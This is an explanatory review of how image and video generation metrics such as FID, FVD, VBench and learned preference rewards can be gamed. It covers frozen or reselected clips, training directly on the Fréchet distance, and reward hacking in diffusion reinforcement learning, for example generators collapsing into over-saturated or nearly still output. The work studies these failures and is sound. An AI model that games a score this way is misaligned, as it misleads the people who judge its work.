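Freezing the clips holds the quality of the motion constant, but the quality of the pictures can still vary. Among DIGAN's moving clips of tai chi, those with the highest weights looked clearly better than those with the lowest. Part of the fall from 230.64 to 115.55 may therefore come from choosing better still pictures. The test shows that FVD can improve a great deal with no improvement in motion, but it doesn't show that quality was otherwise constant.

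### Why the features matter

I3D's training didn't require it to use frame order much, because a single frame is often enough to identify one of its 400 human actions. As Ge and colleagues point out, a network can recognise "playing saxophone" by finding a saxophone, because no other category in the training data has one. The player's movements add little. Clips of the sky are also unlike most of I3D's training data, so its features describe them poorly.

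To find out which part of the training was responsible, Ge and colleagues compared two networks of similar size, both trained on the same 400-action dataset as I3D. TimeSformer was trained to name the actions, and VideoMAE-v1 to reconstruct hidden parts of the clips. When the blurred Sky Time-lapse clips also flickered, the distance rose by 9.9% with TimeSformer and by 221.4% with VideoMAE-v1. With TimeSformer trained on Something-Something-v2 instead, the rise was still only 10.2%. The training task therefore seems to matter more than the data, possibly because a network can't fill in a missing patch accurately without information about how the scene changes from frame to frame.

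Changing the feature extractor does not fully solve the problem, because two variants of VideoMAE-v2 can give opposite results on the same frozen videos. Ge and colleagues also tested a variant further trained to name actions. On UCF-101, it gave DIGAN's frozen clips a distance of 357.61 and its moving clips 358.80, so removing all motion barely changed the score. With this variant's features, reselected frozen clips scored better than ordinary moving ones in five of the ten combinations. That was a worse result than I3D's, even though the variant was more sensitive to flicker.

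For still images, Lee and Kim found that FID can rise for a reason unrelated to visible faults. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 15 to 50 denoising steps, and compared them with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. More steps improved ImageReward scores but worsened FID. About two-thirds of the rise in FID lay along one direction in Inception's features. Lee and Kim matched that direction to a list of photographic concepts and found that it ran mainly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. With more steps, the generated images moved further towards simple pictures and away from COCO.

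FID worked correctly here, because the generated images differed from COCO in composition and a distance between two collections should reflect that. The worse FID does not mean that each picture declined in quality. However, the evidence that the pictures improved comes from ImageReward, which is itself a proxy metric, and the name of the direction fits only approximately.

### Training directly on the Fréchet distance

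Reselection leaves the generator unchanged, but Yang and colleagues trained image generators to minimise the Fréchet distance itself. The formula has a gradient, so in principle any developer could do this. However, a reliable estimate needs around 50,000 images, and passing gradients through that many at every step would take too much computation. An estimate from a single batch of 1,024 images is too noisy, and when Yang and colleagues trained on one batch at a time, FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

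Their method, FD-loss, uses many images to estimate the distance but only the latest batch to calculate gradients. At each step, the generator produces 1,024 images and a feature extractor processes them. The trainer then updates two running averages, one of the features (μ) and one of their products with each other (M), and obtains the covariance from them:

μ ← 0.999 μ + 0.001 μ_batch

M ← 0.999 M + 0.001 M_batch

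Σ = M − μμᵀ

The trainer computes the Fréchet distance from μ and Σ and adjusts the generator to reduce it, treating the contribution of earlier batches as fixed. This training requires only the mean and covariance of the real images, which Yang and colleagues calculated once in advance.

The method lowered the FID of the largest version of pMF, a one-step image generator, from 2.29 to 0.72. FID on ImageNet measures distance from the training photographs. The validation photographs are a different sample and score 1.68, so by this measure the generated images were closer to the training photographs than other real ImageNet photographs were.

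To check this against other features, Yang and colleagues proposed a ratio:

ratio = distance from generated to training images / distance from validation to training images

FDr⁶ is the average of the metric across six feature extractors, including Inception and newer networks such as DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Lower is better, and real validation photographs score exactly 1. The table shows results for the smallest version of pMF, trained on different features.

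| Training | FID | Inception Score | Six-feature ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base generator) | 3.31 | 254.6 | 13.70 |
| Inception features | 0.81 | 294.5 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 features | 4.89 | 347.1 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP2 features | 7.71 | 399.4 | 5.85 |
| Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE features | 0.94 | 307.8 | 4.20 |
| Inception-based scores, pushed to an extreme | 2.09 | 660 | 50.66 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 232.2 | 1.00 |

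This generator's images improved when its developers trained it to optimise FID. Yang and colleagues judged them visibly better than the base model's, and the distance also fell in the feature spaces not used in training. With DINOv2, for example, the ratio dropped from 10.13 to 7.52.

FID fell by three-quarters but the six-feature ratio fell by only about a fifth, so the improvement was much smaller than FID alone indicated. The generator with the lowest FID also didn't produce the best images. Yang and colleagues judged that versions trained on newer features produced objects with better structure, even when their FID was worse than the untrained model's.

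Yang and colleagues used FD-loss to turn JiT, a generator that normally works in many steps, into a one-step generator. When they trained the smallest version with Inception features alone, its FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76, but its six-feature ratio rose from 15.65 to 22.48. The switch to one step doesn't explain the rise on its own, because training on the three sets of features together also produced a one-step generator, and its ratio was 5.53.

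The extreme run in the table was a deliberate test of over-optimisation. Yang and colleagues trained on Inception-based scores and raised the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the generator, to 100 times its usual value. FID still improved from the base model's 3.31 to 2.09, and the Inception Score rose to 660, nearly three times that of real photographs. But the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and the six-feature ratio almost quadrupled. Yang and colleagues had developed the ratio after repeatedly seeing similar results in early experiments, with an FID between 0.9 and 2.1 and an Inception Score between 500 and 900. So an experimenter could get these results without intending an attack, although training on the Inception Score is uncommon.

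Yang and colleagues then had 17 participants compare pairs of anonymous three-by-three grids of images and choose the one with higher visual fidelity or declare a tie, which yielded 2,929 valid votes. In all three families of generators, voters preferred the models trained with FD-loss to the originals. They still preferred real photographs to the best of these models, even though the model had the better FID (0.77, against 1.68 for the photographs, where lower is better).

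The vote covered only models trained on the three sets of features together, so it supports training on several kinds of features but doesn't confirm that people would see an improvement after training on FID alone. The evidence for that is the judgement of Yang and colleagues and the ratios in other feature spaces.

Developers can also optimise the six-feature ratio. The best-rated model averaged 1.89, compared with 1.00 for real photographs. Its ratio was 0.35 with MAE features, which it had trained on, and 5.77 with the held-out CLIP features. The CLIP ratio suggests a much larger remaining gap than the average does. But it fell from 11.68 during training, so the gain extended beyond the features the model had trained on.

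### A frozen-clip calculation for VBench

The earlier estimate that freezing every clip would raise LaVie's VBench Quality score from 78.8 to 79.5 is this reference's own calculation from the sub-scores Huang and colleagues published. The table shows the steps, which use the weights and bounds in VBench's published code. The calculation assumes that picture quality stays the same and that the interpolation network rebuilds a repeated frame perfectly.

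| Sub-score (weight) | LaVie, raw | Bounds in the code | LaVie, rescaled | Frozen, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency (1) | 91.41 | 14.62 to 100 | 89.9 | 100 |
| Background consistency (1) | 97.47 | 26.15 to 100 | 96.6 | 100 |
| Temporal flickering (1) | 98.30 | 62.93 to 100 | 95.4 | 100 |
| Motion smoothness (1) | 96.38 | 70.60 to 99.75 | 88.4 | 100 |
| Dynamic degree (0.5) | 49.72 | 0 to 100 | 49.7 | 0 |
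| Aesthetic quality (1) | 54.94 | 0 to 100 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Imaging quality (1) | 61.90 | 0 to 100 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Quality (weighted average) | | | 78.8 | 79.5 |

The bounds increase the advantage of steady video. Motion smoothness has a range of only about 29 points, so one raw point moves its rescaled value by 3.4 points. Dynamic degree has a range of 100 points and half the weight. One raw point of motion smoothness therefore adds as much to Quality as 6.9 points of dynamic degree, and one raw point of subject consistency adds as much as 2.3 points of dynamic degree.

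Freezing raises Quality whenever the rescaled steadiness scores have more to gain than motion has to lose. If S is the sum of the four rescaled steadiness scores and D is dynamic degree, all as fractions of 1, the condition is

4 − S > 0.5 × D

For LaVie, the left side is 0.296 and the right side is 0.249, so freezing would raise its Quality score. At the same steadiness, it would not have done so if more than 59% of LaVie's clips had contained motion. A steadier model has less to gain from freezing. For example, freezing would lower Quality by about 1.9 points for a hypothetical model with raw scores of 97 on both consistency measures, 99 on flickering and smoothness, and motion in half of its clips.

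Video that barely moves can exploit the formula better than completely still video. If every LaVie clip moved just enough to pass the threshold for dynamic degree, that sub-score would be 100, and the steadiness scores might remain near their ceilings. The quality score could then approach 87.2, nearly eight points above that of the frozen version. That is an upper limit, because even slight movement lowers the steadiness scores somewhat.

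VBench's code includes a motion filter for its temporal flickering test. The filter removes moving clips and keeps still ones, including frozen clips, because measuring flicker separately from movement requires static scenes.

### Wrong rankings without an attack

Most of these attacks bear little resemblance to ordinary development. No generator would naturally produce Chen's noise, and people would quickly notice if a developer published frozen clips as videos. Reselection requires thousands of spare outputs and an optimiser that works on the score itself. The attacks show that the metrics have weaknesses, but not how often normal training or model selection exploits them.

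Kynkäänniemi and colleagues described a generator, FastGAN, that was trained with the help of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its FID was comparable to StyleGAN2's, but people rated its images worse. Nobody had tried to manipulate the score. The pretrained network had probably made FastGAN's images more like real ones in the features that FID measures, without improving how they looked by as much.

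Ge and colleagues re-examined two video results. In the first, they replaced a component of StyleGAN-V that controls motion, and the altered model's longer clips fell into repeated patterns. Over 128 frames, the standard FVD still improved from 190.82 to 172.71, while the distance computed with the motion-sensitive version of VideoMAE-v2 worsened from 332.80 to 616.74. Over 16 frames, even the standard FVD favoured the original model. In the second, DIGAN generated clips much longer than its training clips, and repetitive motion artefacts appeared, yet FVD improved from 155.58 for the first 16 frames to 141.82 for frames 128 to 144.

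A developer who chose models by FVD alone would have made the wrong choice in the StyleGAN-V case. But both cases involve clips of the sky, which I3D handles badly, and Ge and colleagues selected them because earlier researchers had already noticed the contradiction, so they can't be used to estimate how often FVD misranks ordinary models. Ge and colleagues also cite studies in which FVD reliably tracked training progress and helped to choose settings.

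## Image generators trained on learned preference scores

It is easier to tell whether image quality improved along with a score in a training experiment than in a comparison of published models, because the researcher knows which score the training was meant to raise and people can judge the images separately.

### Training a diffusion model on a reward

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, which applies policy gradients to the denoising steps of a diffusion model. DDPO scores only the finished images, then makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. DRaFT, which Kevin Clark and colleagues published the same year, instead passes the gradient of the reward back through the denoising steps. This requires a differentiable scorer and a lot of memory.

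### Failures from 2023 and 2024

Both methods soon led to metric gaming. DDPO produced the generator that wrote the number of animals into the picture. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to raise an aesthetic score, the generator ended up making very similar, high-scoring images.

DDPO's original experiments used at most 398 prompts. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with about 1.5 million prompts from real users, and compared five methods:

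- a scaled-up version of DDPO, their own method
- DRaFT
- ReFL, which also uses the reward's gradient
- RAFT, which repeatedly trains the generator on its own highest-scoring images
- reward-weighted training, which uses images from the original generator and gives high scorers more weight

Raters compared images from the scaled-up DDPO with images from each rival on 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison. The scores in the table are for the user prompts.

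| Method | ImageReward (used in training) | Aesthetic score (held out) | Rank with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up DDPO | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |
| No reward training | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward but came fourth with the raters. Its images, like DRaFT's, were often over-detailed and full of high-frequency noise (fine grain). RAFT came second on the held-out aesthetic score but last with the raters. The rank correlation with the raters' order (1 is perfect agreement) works out at 0.3 for ImageReward and 0.1 for the aesthetic score. Five methods are too few to judge either score in general.

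In the same experiment, raters preferred the scaled-up DDPO to the original Stable Diffusion 2 in 80.3% of comparisons. The DDPO model was also trained in the ordinary way on real images with captions, which was meant to limit over-optimisation.

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues suspect that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradient. This is plausible, but the high-frequency noise that other researchers had reported for fast generators doesn't always appear. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) trained a two-step generator, with one variant using ImageReward's gradient directly, and didn't see this noise. Their main method raised ImageReward from 0.781 to 0.998, at a checkpoint they chose using FID. Neither these figures nor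 their own inspection of the images shows whether people preferred the result.

### How well the scores matched human labels

Kim and colleagues measured how often reward models were wrong before any training. They generated 27,500 images for 550 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three annotators marked each image as a good or bad match to its prompt. On 100 varied prompts, ImageReward scored 0.76 and PickScore 0.75 for telling good matches from bad ones, so a good match outscored a bad match for the same prompt only about three times in four.

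Their correction, TextNorm, also scores the image against prompts that it should not fit. For a picture of two dogs, the alternatives might be "three dogs" and "three cats". If r₀ is the reward for the real prompt and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for the alternatives, the corrected reward is

e^(r₀/τ) / ( e^(r₀/τ) + e^(r₁/τ) + e^(r₂/τ) + … )

where τ controls how much small differences count. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a picture gets a reward of 1.0 for "two dogs". If its reward for "three dogs", the only alternative, is 0.5, the corrected reward is 0.99. If "three dogs" gets 0.9, the corrected reward drops to 0.73, because the reward model barely distinguishes the two descriptions.

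The full version is an ensemble that combines corrected rewards from ImageReward and PickScore, and on some prompts it subtracts a penalty when the two disagree. It scored 0.79 on the varied prompts and 0.81 on counting prompts, where PickScore alone had scored 0.73.

Most of the improvement came from combining the two models. PickScore alone averaged 0.76 across the benchmark, PickScore with alternative prompts from a language model averaged 0.78, and the ensemble averaged 0.82. With randomly chosen alternatives, the score fell to 0.64. These results may slightly overstate the method's performance, because Kim and colleagues tuned its settings on the same benchmark.

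Kim and colleagues then trained generators on the corrected reward, TextNorm, and asked three annotators to compare the images with those from the original generator and from generators trained on ImageReward or PickScore. With supervised training on high-scoring images, the annotators preferred TextNorm's images for match to the prompt about twice as often as the alternatives, and rated image quality similar or slightly better. With DDPO, match to the prompt improved more, but image quality suffered. They suggest this happened because the benchmark's annotators had mainly judged the match, and DDPO optimised harder for it.

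### Training on one score and testing on another

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used held-out metrics to look for over-optimisation. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic predictor and tracked ImageReward, trained it on HPSv2 and tracked PickScore, and trained it on PickScore and tracked HPSv2. The generator may be learning quirks of the reward if the held-out score falls or climbs only slowly while the training score rises. DDPO gained reward faster with 100 updates per round of sampling than with two, but the held-out scores showed worse over-optimisation.

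Their method also estimates a reward for each intermediate denoising step, using a small additional network called a critic. The trainer periodically resets the critic's active neurons so that the critic doesn't stay fitted to its earliest training samples. At the same training score, this method achieved higher held-out scores than DDPO or AlignProp, a gradient method like DRaFT. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared images from generators with aesthetic scores of about 7, those from DDPO and AlignProp had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight, while those from their method were more varied.

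No independent raters judged these images. The held-out scores are some evidence that the method generalises, but PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were all trained on people's choices between generated images, so they may share weaknesses.

### Group-normalised rewards and the collapse at step 160

Many newer generators, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, follow a fixed path from noise to picture. This gives a policy-gradient trainer no random steps to make more or less probable. Flow-GRPO (2025) solves this by adding fresh noise along the path. It then applies group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a method that developers first used for language models. The trainer generates a group of images for each prompt and turns their rewards into advantages:

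advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The training update makes images with a positive advantage more probable and images with a negative advantage less probable. The size of the advantage determines how strongly each image affects the update.

*Pref-GRPO* reports a run that used this method to train FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv2 as the reward model and eight images per prompt. At around step 160, the run collapsed into over-saturated images. A similar run with another reward model, UnifiedReward, drifted more gradually towards unnaturally dark images.

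*Pref-GRPO* proposes that the cause is an "illusory advantage". Images for the same prompt often look alike, so a reward model gives them almost equal scores. Training then divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which makes tiny differences large. Suppose four images score 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, where the gaps are 100 times larger. If the gaps of 0.001 reflect a slight bias towards strong colours, training still pushes the generator to add colour as strongly as if the gaps were large. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, which is consistent with the earlier collapse under HPSv2.

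The remedy replaces each image's score with a win rate. A model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Win rates range from 0 to 1, so they are much more spread out than the original scores.

That spread can't be the whole explanation, because the method also divides win rates by their standard deviation. If the comparisons rank eight images consistently, the advantages always run from −1.53 to 1.53, even when the images are nearly identical. This fixed range does reduce the influence of outliers, since with ordinary scores one unusual image in eight can have an advantage of up to 2.65.

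A control experiment supports the idea that the spacing of the scores matters. Converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates kept the images in the same order but evened out the gaps between scores, and this greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures. The table compares this run with the others. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images follow their prompts, and the other three columns are held-out preference or aesthetic scores.

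| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
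| Pairwise model (full method) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training on HPSv2 raised all three held-out preference scores, although the images tended to be over-saturated. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the training had worked. But prompt-following scores fell, including GenEval's counting score, which dropped from 71.56 to 62.81.

This also weakens the evidence for the remedy. The full method scores best in every column, but three of those columns did not reveal the problem with HPSv2. Switching UnifiedReward from scores to win rates accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84-point improvement on UniGenBench. The rest came with the change to a pairwise reward model. Win rates may therefore help mainly with stability, while the pairwise model may help mainly with following prompts.

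### Similar scores, different preferences

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, asked people to compare generators whose benchmark scores were almost equal. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 on either PickScore or OCR accuracy, which measures whether text-recognition software can read the words the prompt asked for. For each target, they trained one version with Flow-GRPO and another with their own method, Adv-GRPO, which adds reference images from another generator, Qwen-Image.

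Mao and colleagues noticed that existing reward models gave low scores to many good reference images. Adv-GRPO therefore treats it as a warning when generated images begin to score higher than the references on average, and adjusts the last layers of PickScore to raise the references' scores and lower those of the generated images. OCR accuracy is a fixed rule that can't be adjusted, so Adv-GRPO combines it with each image's similarity to a reference.

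Flow-GRPO raised PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, and Adv-GRPO raised it to 22.78. Both raised OCR accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91.

Mao and colleagues also trained a version that doesn't use a preference score. They trained a small classifier, attached to the image network DINO, to tell reference images from generated ones. The classifier's output is the reward, so the reward increases as the generated images become harder to distinguish from the references.

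Twelve expert raters chose between pairs of images on aesthetics, image quality and match to the prompt. These were the main win rates:

| Adv-GRPO's reward | Rival | Question | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO, PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| OCR | Flow-GRPO, OCR | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| PickScore | Original generator | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| OCR | Original generator | Match to prompt | 77.6% |
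| DINO | Original generator | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO, DINO similarity | Image quality | 66.3% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO, DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO, PickScore | Image quality | 93.5% |
| DINO | Supervised fine-tuning | Aesthetics and image quality | Over 70% on each |

The introduction to the paper lists the 70.0% under aesthetics, but the abstract and the results section both give it as image quality.

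The number of judgements is also unclear. The main text describes ten comparisons with 100 prompts each and 12,000 judgements in total, or 1,200 per comparison. The appendix describes 100 questions with three raters each, or 300 judgements. If those 300 covered all ten comparisons, each win rate would be based on about 30 judgements, and a result of 70% would have a margin of error of around 16 percentage points. The larger total fits the results better, because neither 30 nor 300 votes can produce exactly 72.4% or 93.5%, unless the raters' votes were averaged in some other way.

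The gap between score and preference is widest in the 93.5% result. The DINO-trained generator had a lower PickScore than the Flow-GRPO model (21.90 versus 22.82), yet raters overwhelmingly judged its images higher in quality.

Part of Adv-GRPO's advantage may come from its reference images, since Flow-GRPO had none when trained on PickScore or OCR. The version of Flow-GRPO trained on DINO similarity did use reference images, so it is a fairer comparison. Adv-GRPO's win rate for image quality against that version was lower but still 66.3%.

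Raters also compared Flow-GRPO with the original generator. They found that training on PickScore made image quality worse, and training on OCR made both aesthetics and quality worse. Adv-GRPO reduced these losses but didn't remove them. Its PickScore version still tended to have worse image quality than the original generator, and its OCR version had slightly worse aesthetics.

### What the remedies cost

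A KL penalty lowered scores most clearly. When Mao and colleagues added one to Flow-GRPO, PickScore rose only about an eighth as much as it did without the penalty, to 21.84, and OCR accuracy rose two-thirds as much, to 0.80. From their own inspection, they judged the images to be worse too. They also found the penalty hard to set, because a strong one limits learning and a weak one doesn't prevent reward hacking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that a KL penalty helped less than resetting the critic's neurons, as measured by ImageReward. Neither result rules out that a better-tuned penalty would work better.

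Pairwise rewards take longer to compute. *Pref-GRPO* reports that they took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of 16. None of the reported scores fell with pairwise rewards. The method also tolerated some errors in the comparisons, as reversing 10% of them at random lowered the UniGenBench result only from 69.46 to 67.92. But the evidence that images improved comes from other metrics and example pictures. The only human check was of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that grades UniGenBench. It agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 test judgements.

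Compared with Flow-GRPO, adversarial training with reference images lowered PickScore by 0.04 points and did not reduce OCR accuracy. It is also the remedy with the most direct evidence from human evaluation, although it requires good reference images. Human raters confirmed that the ensemble in TextNorm improved the match to the prompt, but with DDPO it also lowered image quality.

Developers can also add rewards together. Mao and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on PickScore and OCR at once. OCR accuracy stayed at 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the original generator's. In the FLUX.1 experiments, adding CLIP to HPSv2 restored the prompt-following scores and reduced but did not eliminate the over-saturation.

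Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues had more success training a generator on ImageReward, an object detector and a measure of skin-tone diversity together. Joint training kept 84% of the ImageReward gain from training on that score alone. It also avoided the loss of diversity in the skin tones of generated people that training only on ImageReward had caused. These are improvements in the scores used for training, so they show that one generator can improve on several scores at once, but not that people liked the images more.

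### Where score and preference rose together

Score and human preference both rose for the scaled-up DDPO, which raters preferred to the original Stable Diffusion 2 by about four to one. Both also rose for Adv-GRPO on some questions, namely aesthetics when it trained on PickScore and match to the prompt when it trained on OCR. Annotators judged that TextNorm's supervised training improved the match to the prompt. So optimising a learned reward can produce images that people prefer, at least when training stops at a reasonable point or includes something that limits over-optimisation.

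Confirmed cases in which the score rose and preference stayed level are harder to find. The nearest example with human raters is ReFL, which had a much higher ImageReward than the scaled-up DDPO but did worse with people. Its rank doesn't show whether its images were better or worse than the original generator's. To find when preference stops rising, researchers would need human ratings of several checkpoints from the same run, but the human comparisons here used finished models.

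Human raters in a study by Mao and colleagues confirmed that preference fell on at least one question when Flow-GRPO was trained on PickScore or OCR. The same generator can improve on one question and get worse on another. Training Adv-GRPO on PickScore, for example, improved aesthetics but somewhat reduced image quality, a kind of loss that a single overall win rate could hide.

Human preference probably fell with the collapse at step 160, because severe over-saturation is easy to see. But the evidence for the collapse is the researchers' own inspection, as it is for the repetitive styles that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found in images from DDPO and AlignProp. Inspection is enough to detect an obvious collapse, but it's less reliable for deciding which of two good generators people would prefer, especially when the researchers know which one is theirs.

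## Video generators trained on learned rewards

Unlike an image generator, a video generator can raise its score by producing less movement. Whenever something moves, the generator has to redraw it in a new position, and each new drawing may be blurred, misshapen or slightly different from the last. A clip with almost no movement avoids these faults. The frozen-clip tests showed that some metrics give such clips higher scores, but they did not show that ordinary training would lead a generator to make them.

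### Motion against picture quality

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a video reward model on 121,100 videos from five public datasets, with about 680,000 human labels for separate qualities. In *McSc*, they reported a strong negative correlation between the model's scores for motion and visual quality, meaning that clips with little motion tended to score higher on visual quality.

Both scores came from the reward model, so the correlation in people's own ratings may be stronger or weaker. The correlation may also be partly accurate, since a careful judge should give moving clips lower marks for sharpness if current generators blur moving objects. The harm comes from merging the marks into one score. A developer who trains on pairs ranked by that score will tend to use still clips as good examples and moving clips as bad ones, even for prompts that ask for movement.

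The table shows VBench scores for VideoCrafter2, an older text-to-video model, after different kinds of training. VideoDPO is an earlier method that trains on preferred and rejected videos, ranked by an automatic score.

| Training | Total | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.44 | 42.50 | 96.85 | 97.73 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.47 | 40.06 | 95.90 | 96.15 |
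| VideoDPO | 81.93 | 32.64 | 95.69 | 92.18 |
| McSc | 83.97 | 43.26 | 97.24 | 97.88 |

VideoDPO reduced the share of moving clips by almost a quarter, yet the Total score rose by 1.5 points. Dynamic degree, the metric for motion, has only half weight, so the lost motion lowered the Total score by 0.6 points. Slightly more than half of the rise came from the Semantic score, which went from 73.43 to 77.38.

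Smoothness and subject consistency fell along with motion, so this was not a simple trade of motion for steadiness. The smoothness figure may be a mistake, though. With VBench's usual rescaling, a fall from 97.73 to 92.18 would by itself lower the Quality score by 2.9 points, but the reported score rose by 0.9.

McSc also trains on preferred and rejected clips, but it weights them by how much they move:

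weight of preferred clip = 0.5 + σ( motion of preferred clip − motion of rejected clip )

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the rejected clip's weight is 2 minus the preferred clip's weight. If both clips move equally, each has a weight of 1. If the preferred clip scores 2 points lower for motion, its weight drops to 0.62, so the generator imitates it less. The rejected clip's weight rises to 1.38, which pushes the generator harder away from the clip with more motion. It is therefore unclear why the correction works, but dynamic degree did end up slightly above its starting level.

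People who compared 100 groups of videos preferred McSc's to those from VideoDPO and supervised fine-tuning, both overall and for motion, visual quality and match to the prompt. The comparison did not include videos from the original generator. Some of the VBench Totals look wrong. Yang and colleagues report a Total of 85.71 for McSc on a second generator, Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, but its Quality and Semantic scores of 85.77 and 81.84 combine to a Total of 84.98.

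### Training against a fixed reward

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) documents a generator whose videos became nearly still. Most video generators work on latents, compressed versions of the frames that a decoder turns into pictures at the end. Decoding is slow, so Su and colleagues used a latent reward model, which scores the unfinished, noisy latents directly. It passes features from part of the generator's network to a small added network, the reward head, which outputs a score between 0 and 1. The reward model chose the preferred video in 76.4% of the pairs it had not trained on.

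They froze this reward model and trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B to score higher on it. With no other safeguard, the reward approached 0.95 within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15, showed grid-like artefacts by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

In a second run, Su and colleagues combined the reward with the generator's ordinary training on real videos, which served as an anchor. The decline was slower and less obvious. The last two columns of the table give average scores for 256 real and 256 generated latents at one noise level.

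| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Score of real latents | Score of generated latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

Dynamic degree covers 72 clips here, so the number of moving clips fell from 49 to 20. A developer who followed only the reward and subject consistency would have seen steady progress. VBench's Quality score would have fallen by about 3.4 points if the remaining sub-scores were unchanged, because Wan2.1's clips were already very steady and freezing them could do little to offset the lost motion.

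Su and colleagues attribute the decline to the generator's drift away from the reward model's training data. As training went on, the generated clips clustered in a region of the reward model's feature space where scores were uniformly high and had never been corrected using human labels. In a larger sample from a fixed-reward run, only 1.3% of each clip's nearest neighbours came from the other group (real or generated), compared with about half if the groups had been the same size and fully mixed.

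The reward model already scored the generated latents higher than the real ones at step 0, so it overrated the generator's output before training began, and drift then made that error larger.

Su and colleagues suggest three reasons why latent rewards fail so quickly. Latents are continuous, so a tiny change can move the score. No decoder separates the generator from the reward. The gradient also passes through only one denoising step, partly through the same features that the reward model uses.

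The accuracy of the reward model seems to matter too. Su and colleagues built reward models on features from four depths of the generator's network and counted the updates before dynamic degree fell below 30%. This took 850 updates with the reward model whose scores correlated best with VBench's imaging quality (0.54) and 290 with the one whose scores correlated least (0.37). The other two fell in between, also in order of correlation. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a better reward model can be optimised against for longer before quality drops, but four models are a small sample.

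Some of the figures for the fixed reward conflict. The table above gives a dynamic degree of 54.17 and imaging quality of 67.07 at step 500, but another table in *CORE* gives 67.06 and 60.01 at the same step. In the first table, motion fell and picture quality held up, while the second shows the reverse. The tables may describe different runs, but *CORE* doesn't say so. It also describes the anchored reward as having no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates, although the table shows a rise from 0.636 to 0.742. Some aspect of quality declined in every version while the reward did not, but exactly how it declined is uncertain.

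### Retraining the reward during training

Su and colleagues found that continuing to train the reward model on the generator's latest output, an obvious remedy for drift, isn't enough. In their first attempts, they trained the generator toward a score of 0.9 while updating the reward head on the generator's current samples. The faster and slower runs in the table differ in learning rate.

| Run | Step | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Aesthetic quality | Subject consistency | Background consistency | Motion smoothness |
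|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 60.34 | 96.35 | 97.00 | 98.66 |
| Retrained reward, faster | 350 | 83.72 | 62.71 | 56.65 | 94.57 | 96.02 | 98.39 |
| Retrained reward, faster | 400 | 70.83 | 62.79 | 60.82 | 96.32 | 96.91 | 98.46 |
| Retrained reward, faster | 450 | 16.67 | 57.61 | 63.56 | 97.07 | 97.56 | 98.81 |
| Retrained reward, slower | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 59.56 | 95.59 | 96.11 | 96.89 |
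| Retrained reward, slower | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 64.03 | 97.50 | 98.30 | 99.15 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 64.47 | 92.89 | 98.21 | 97.61 |

In both runs, motion first increased and then almost disappeared. In the faster one, the number of moving clips dropped from 51 to 12 within 50 steps. Motion smoothness, aesthetic quality and both consistency scores ended higher than the original generator's.

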